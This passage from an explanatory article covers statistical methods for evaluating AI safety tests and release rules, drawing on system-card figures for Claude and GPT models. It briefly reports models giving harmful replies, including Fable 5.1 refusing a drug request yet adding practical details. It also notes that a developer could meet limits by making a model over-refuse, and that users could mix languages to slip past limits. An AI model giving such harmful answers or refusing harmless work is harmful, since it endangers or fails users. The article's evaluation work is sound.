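With 300 prompts, ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 independent ones. Collecting more answers per prompt can't raise that figure above 600. An analyst who treats all 3,000 as independent will report margins of error less than half as wide as they should be.

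Repeated answers are still useful in a paired comparison. If the old model violates the policy in one answer out of ten and the new model in six out of ten, evaluators could easily miss the change by comparing a single answer from each.

### No failures in 300 prompts

If a test cell has no violations in 300 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no violations would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In general, the 95% upper limit after $n$ prompts without a violation is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

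All of this applies only to prompts like those in the test. Testing three thousand blunt requests gives little information about how the model would respond to an attacker who spends an hour rewording one.

### False alarms among 35 comparisons

If nothing has changed in any of the 35 cells, testing each at the 5% level will still flag 1.75 of them on average (35 × 0.05). If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. About half of these false alarms will look like improvements, and a developer may be tempted to announce those and dismiss the rest.

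One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting the rise from 2% to 4% in a cell would then take about 2,360 prompts per model instead of 1,140. Another remedy, which takes fewer prompts overall, is to retest only the cells flagged in the first round, using new prompts. On average, fewer than 0.1 false alarms would recur in the second round. But if each round has 80% power, a real rise would have only a 64% chance of being detected in both, so the second sample should be larger.

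OpenAI disclosed that it used a looser standard for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 10% significance level and no correction for multiple comparisons. It compared the new model's rewritten replies to past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5's and found significant changes in two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The looser standard catches more real changes, but it also makes each significant result more likely to be a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that the rise in sexual content didn't materially change the model's risk.

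When violations are rare, detecting an increase takes many replies. For a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, a test with 80% power needs about 185,000 replies per model, even at the 10% significance level. A set of difficult prompts needs far fewer replies because it produces more violations, but its scores don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use.

### When the test changes

A score can also change because the developer has changed the test. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview behaved appropriately in 94% (±7 percentage points) of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the later system card for Opus 4.8, the same model scored 54% (±14). By then, Anthropic had switched to a newer model to play the user and grade the conversations. The simulated user was more persuasive, and the grading was slightly stricter.

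Changing the prompts has a similar effect. Opus 4.6's violation rate on single messages was 0.36% in its own system card. Two months later, its rate was 0.73% in the Mythos Preview system card, after Anthropic had added prompts about illegal drugs and reorganised other categories.

Anyone comparing scores from two system cards could mistake changes like these for changes in the model. The developer should therefore rerun the old model on the new test, with the same judge, and compare only those results with the new model's. Anthropic does this in its cards. If the judge makes different errors in different languages, the developer also has to correct for them before comparing the languages.

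Rerunning the old model doesn't help if the sample is too small. On the updated self-harm conversations, Opus 4.8 scored 58% and Opus 4.7 scored 44%, each with a margin of ±14 points. The difference could be a real improvement, but the test can't establish that. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 200 conversations per model, and judging by the margins, Anthropic probably used about 50.

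### What averages hide

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of harmful prompts in six languages and 70% in a seventh. The average is

$$\frac{6 \times 98 + 70}{7} = 94\%.$$

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of harmful prompts in six languages but only 70% in a seventh. Its average is 94%, the same as that of a model that scores 94% in every language, but the two models need different fixes. Weighting the average by use can hide the problem even more. If only 1% of conversations are in the weak language, the weighted average is 97.7%, although people who use that language get harmful answers to 30% of harmful prompts.

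Averages over types of harm can mislead in the same way. Mythos Preview responded safely to 97.84% of harmful prompts overall, but Anthropic found that it responded inappropriately to more than 25% of harmful prompts about illegal drugs, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Splitting the results by language would not have revealed this, because the scores in seven languages were all within about half a point of one another. A developer needs to look at the results by language, by type of harm, and by combinations of the two where there are enough prompts.

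### Four release rules

A release rule turns these results into a decision. The table below uses invented figures to show how four common rules can lead to different decisions about the same models. The limits are an average violation rate of 3%, a violation rate of 6% in the worst cell, a gap from English of 2 percentage points, and a rise of 1 percentage point since the previous model.

| Model | English | Portuguese | Hindi | Thai | Average | Largest gap from English | Largest rise since previous model | Rules it passes |
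|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 2.75% | 7 points | 0 | Average, change |
| B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 4.75% | 0.5 points | 3 points | Worst cell, gap |
| C | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 3.5% | 2% | 3 points | 0 | Average, worst cell, change |

The average has the smallest margin of error because it uses every prompt. If the developer weights it by use, it also comes closest to measuring total harm. But model A would pass if judged by the average, even though it gives harmful answers in Thai eight times as often as in English.

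A limit on the worst cell protects people who use less common languages. It also suits cases where the threat comes from attackers, who can choose whichever language works best. However, the worst cell's score is noisy. If all 35 cells had a true violation rate of 2% and the developer tested each with 300 prompts, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one cell scored 4% or more. A developer using this rule should retest the worst cells before acting on their scores.

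Limiting the safety gap between English and other languages is a way of treating users equally, and a large gap can show that safety training has not carried over to a language. But the developer can close the gap by making the model less safe in English. Under this limit, the developer would reject model C in favour of model B, even though B is less safe in all four languages. The limit also assumes that English is the safest language, which is not always true.

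Comparing the new model with the previous one shows whether the update will make people worse off, and it lets the developer use paired prompts. However, the rule accepts any problem the previous model already had. It also permits slow decline, since five releases that each add 0.9 points to the violation rate would all pass while raising it by 4.5 points in total. A newly supported language or a longer context window may have no earlier result to compare with.

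The best basis for a decision is probably a limit on every cell, stricter for more severe harms, and a limit on the rise since the previous model. The average helps track progress and the gap from English helps find the cause of a problem, but neither should be enough to approve a release. The developer also needs limits on false refusals, because otherwise it could meet every other limit by making the model refuse more.

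The developer should set all these limits before seeing the results, and decide how to treat uncertain results. If a cell has six violations in 300 prompts, its measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Under a limit of 3%, the cell has not clearly passed or failed. For severe harms, the developer should require the top of the interval to be below the limit, and test more prompts if it isn't. For milder harms, the measured rate may be enough.

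### The case of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, shows how much a release decision can depend on the product. Anthropic tested single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It tested the model both without a system prompt, as developers get it through the API (the interface for building their own products), and with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer website. The results don't reflect the additional safeguards, such as classifiers, that Anthropic uses in production.

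| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.59% (±0.08) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |

The system prompt, a few paragraphs of instructions, prevented about 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and caused three or four extra refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. The reduction in harmful responses easily justifies the extra refusals.

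Under a rule based on the change from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 would qualify for release on claude.ai, where its harmless response rate is almost the same and it refuses fewer harmless requests. Without the system prompt, the violation rate rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, a difference well outside the reported margins. A developer that limited this increase to 1 percentage point would have had to fix the problem or add safeguards before offering the model through the API.

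Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, and less of it came from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. This is a reasonable defence, since public health workers give similar advice, but it doesn't apply to the other two areas.

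The API results still matter because companies that build on the API may not write safety instructions as good as Anthropic's. In longer conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately 84% of the time (±6) without the system prompt and every time with it. Anthropic encourages API customers to add their own safeguards. A stronger measure would be to supply safety instructions by default, so that they are absent only if a customer deliberately removes them.

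Outsiders can't apply the other two rules, because the table combines all seven languages. If each language has equal weight, a single language with a 37% violation rate could account for all the violations recorded without the system prompt, while no language's rate on claude.ai could exceed 3.3%. Anthropic's earlier results make it unlikely that one language accounts for all the violations, but only a breakdown by language could rule it out.

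Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on safeguards and harmlessness in the new system card also. Customers deciding whether to use Fable 5.2 should rely on the scores in that section, because Fable 5.1's scores are for a different model.

### What developers publish by language and length

Anthropic published results for each language earlier in 2026. The table shows violation rates, converted from Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and false refusal rates, all in percent.

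| Language | Opus 4.6, violations | Opus 4.6, false refusals | Mythos Preview, violations | Mythos Preview, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.37 | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 1.09 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.47 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.54 | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.35 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

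Opus 4.6 had its highest violation rate in English, almost seven times the rate in Arabic. But it refused harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi about three times as often as in English, so it seems to have been more cautious in those languages, not better at recognising harm. The differences were much smaller for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave no margins of error for individual languages, so small differences may be noise.

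These tables show that publishing both rates by language is practical. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic still ran its single-message tests in seven languages but published only the combined results.

The same caution applies to other developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card breaks down its disallowed-content results by type of harm, and its jailbreak results by how much effort the attacker can put in. It doesn't break down either set by language or input length. OpenAI may well have those figures internally, particularly since its real ChatGPT conversations come in many languages and lengths.

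Meta gave more detail in 2024, publishing separate safety results for long inputs and for each language Llama 3.1 supports. Google DeepMind's researchers have published results for cyberattack detectors on very long inputs, a narrower subject than the safety of a whole model. Outside researchers have compared Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen across languages, which at least gives customers an independent check on those models.

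None of these results shows how a model behaves when a long input is in a language other than English. A developer could fill this gap with a table covering two or three languages at two or three lengths. Each cell should include both error rates, the number of prompts, the margin of error, and who or what graded the answers.

### What to do when a cell fails

Before acting on a failed cell, the developer should have a native speaker read the violations, and should then retest the cell with new prompts. If the failure is real, the developer has several options.

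| Response | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The cause is known and there is time to test again | Every score for the old weights is out of date |
| Add or tighten a filter | Tests show that the filter catches these violations | More false alarms |
| Change the system prompt | The developer controls the product | Customers can leave the instructions out |
| Cap the input length | Failures begin above a known length | Legitimate users lose the longer window too |
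| Withhold support for the language | The model is also weak at ordinary tasks in it | People can still write to the model in that language |
| Release with a warning | The harm is mild and product builders can act on the warning | It doesn't stop anyone who wants a harmful answer |
| Delay the release | The harm is severe or the developer will publish the weights | Users wait longer for the improvements |

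Retraining is most likely to work when the developer knows what went wrong. During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed the model refusing too many harmless requests and traced the problem to prompts containing images. Later training reduced these refusals, whereas adding more text examples might have had little effect.

Suppose the highest acceptable violation rate is 3%, and a model gives harmful answers to 27 of 300 harmful prompts in Thai at 128,000 tokens, a rate of 9%. A filter that catches half of those answers would lower the rate to 4.5%, which is still too high. At 32,000 tokens, the model gives three harmful answers in 300, and the top of the confidence interval is just under 3%. The developer could release the model with a 32,000-token limit for Thai and raise that limit after retraining.

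A limit on the context window that applies only to some languages is hard to enforce. Software would have to recognise a Thai request at the end of an English document, and users could mix languages to get round the limit. If the failures involve severe harm, it is safer to limit the window in every language until the developer has fixed them.

Withdrawing support for Thai does little to prevent misuse unless the developer also blocks Thai inputs, which would shut out people with ordinary questions.

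A developer can also restrict who gets the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws could also help attackers. A developer could similarly offer a model with an untested million-token window first to a few companies that agree to report problems.

A company that publishes its model's weights can't impose an input limit, a filter or a system prompt on people who download the model, so a severe failure should lead to retraining or delay. A developer that hosts its model can reverse a mistake within hours, so it can reasonably accept a little more uncertainty.

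### Monitoring after release

The developer should keep measuring both error rates after release, but a random sample of conversations will contain too few from the cells that most need attention. If 1% of traffic is in Thai, a random sample of 100,000 replies will contain about 1,000 Thai ones. At a violation rate of 0.07%, those 1,000 replies would include fewer than one violation on average.

The developer would need about 34,000 Thai replies from each period to detect a doubling of that rate. It should therefore sample each language and range of lengths separately, and weight the results when it calculates an overall rate. People should read a sample of the replies that a classifier passes as well as those it flags.

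The developer can use the same data to check its forecasts. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's deployment and compared the results with real use, the forecasts for disallowed content were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its original GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its method too much since making them. Keeping the old method for one more release would avoid this problem. Breaking the results down by language and conversation length would also show whether the forecasts are less accurate for long Hindi conversations than for short English ones.

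User reports can reveal failures that a classifier misses, but reporting rates are hard to compare across languages. If the reporting form is only in English, Thai users may file few complaints simply because they can't read it. The developer should translate the form and have someone who knows the language read the reports.

The developer should also decide in advance what will trigger action. For example, a confirmed weapons-related failure might lead to an immediate block, and a doubling of false refusals in one language to a new round of testing. Someone on duty needs the authority to tighten a filter or lower the input limit without waiting for the next release meeting. When users or researchers report a new jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a fix and tests again. A developer whose model has several languages and a long context window should repeat that test in the other languages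 and with longer inputs, since a fix that works in a short English conversation may fail elsewhere.
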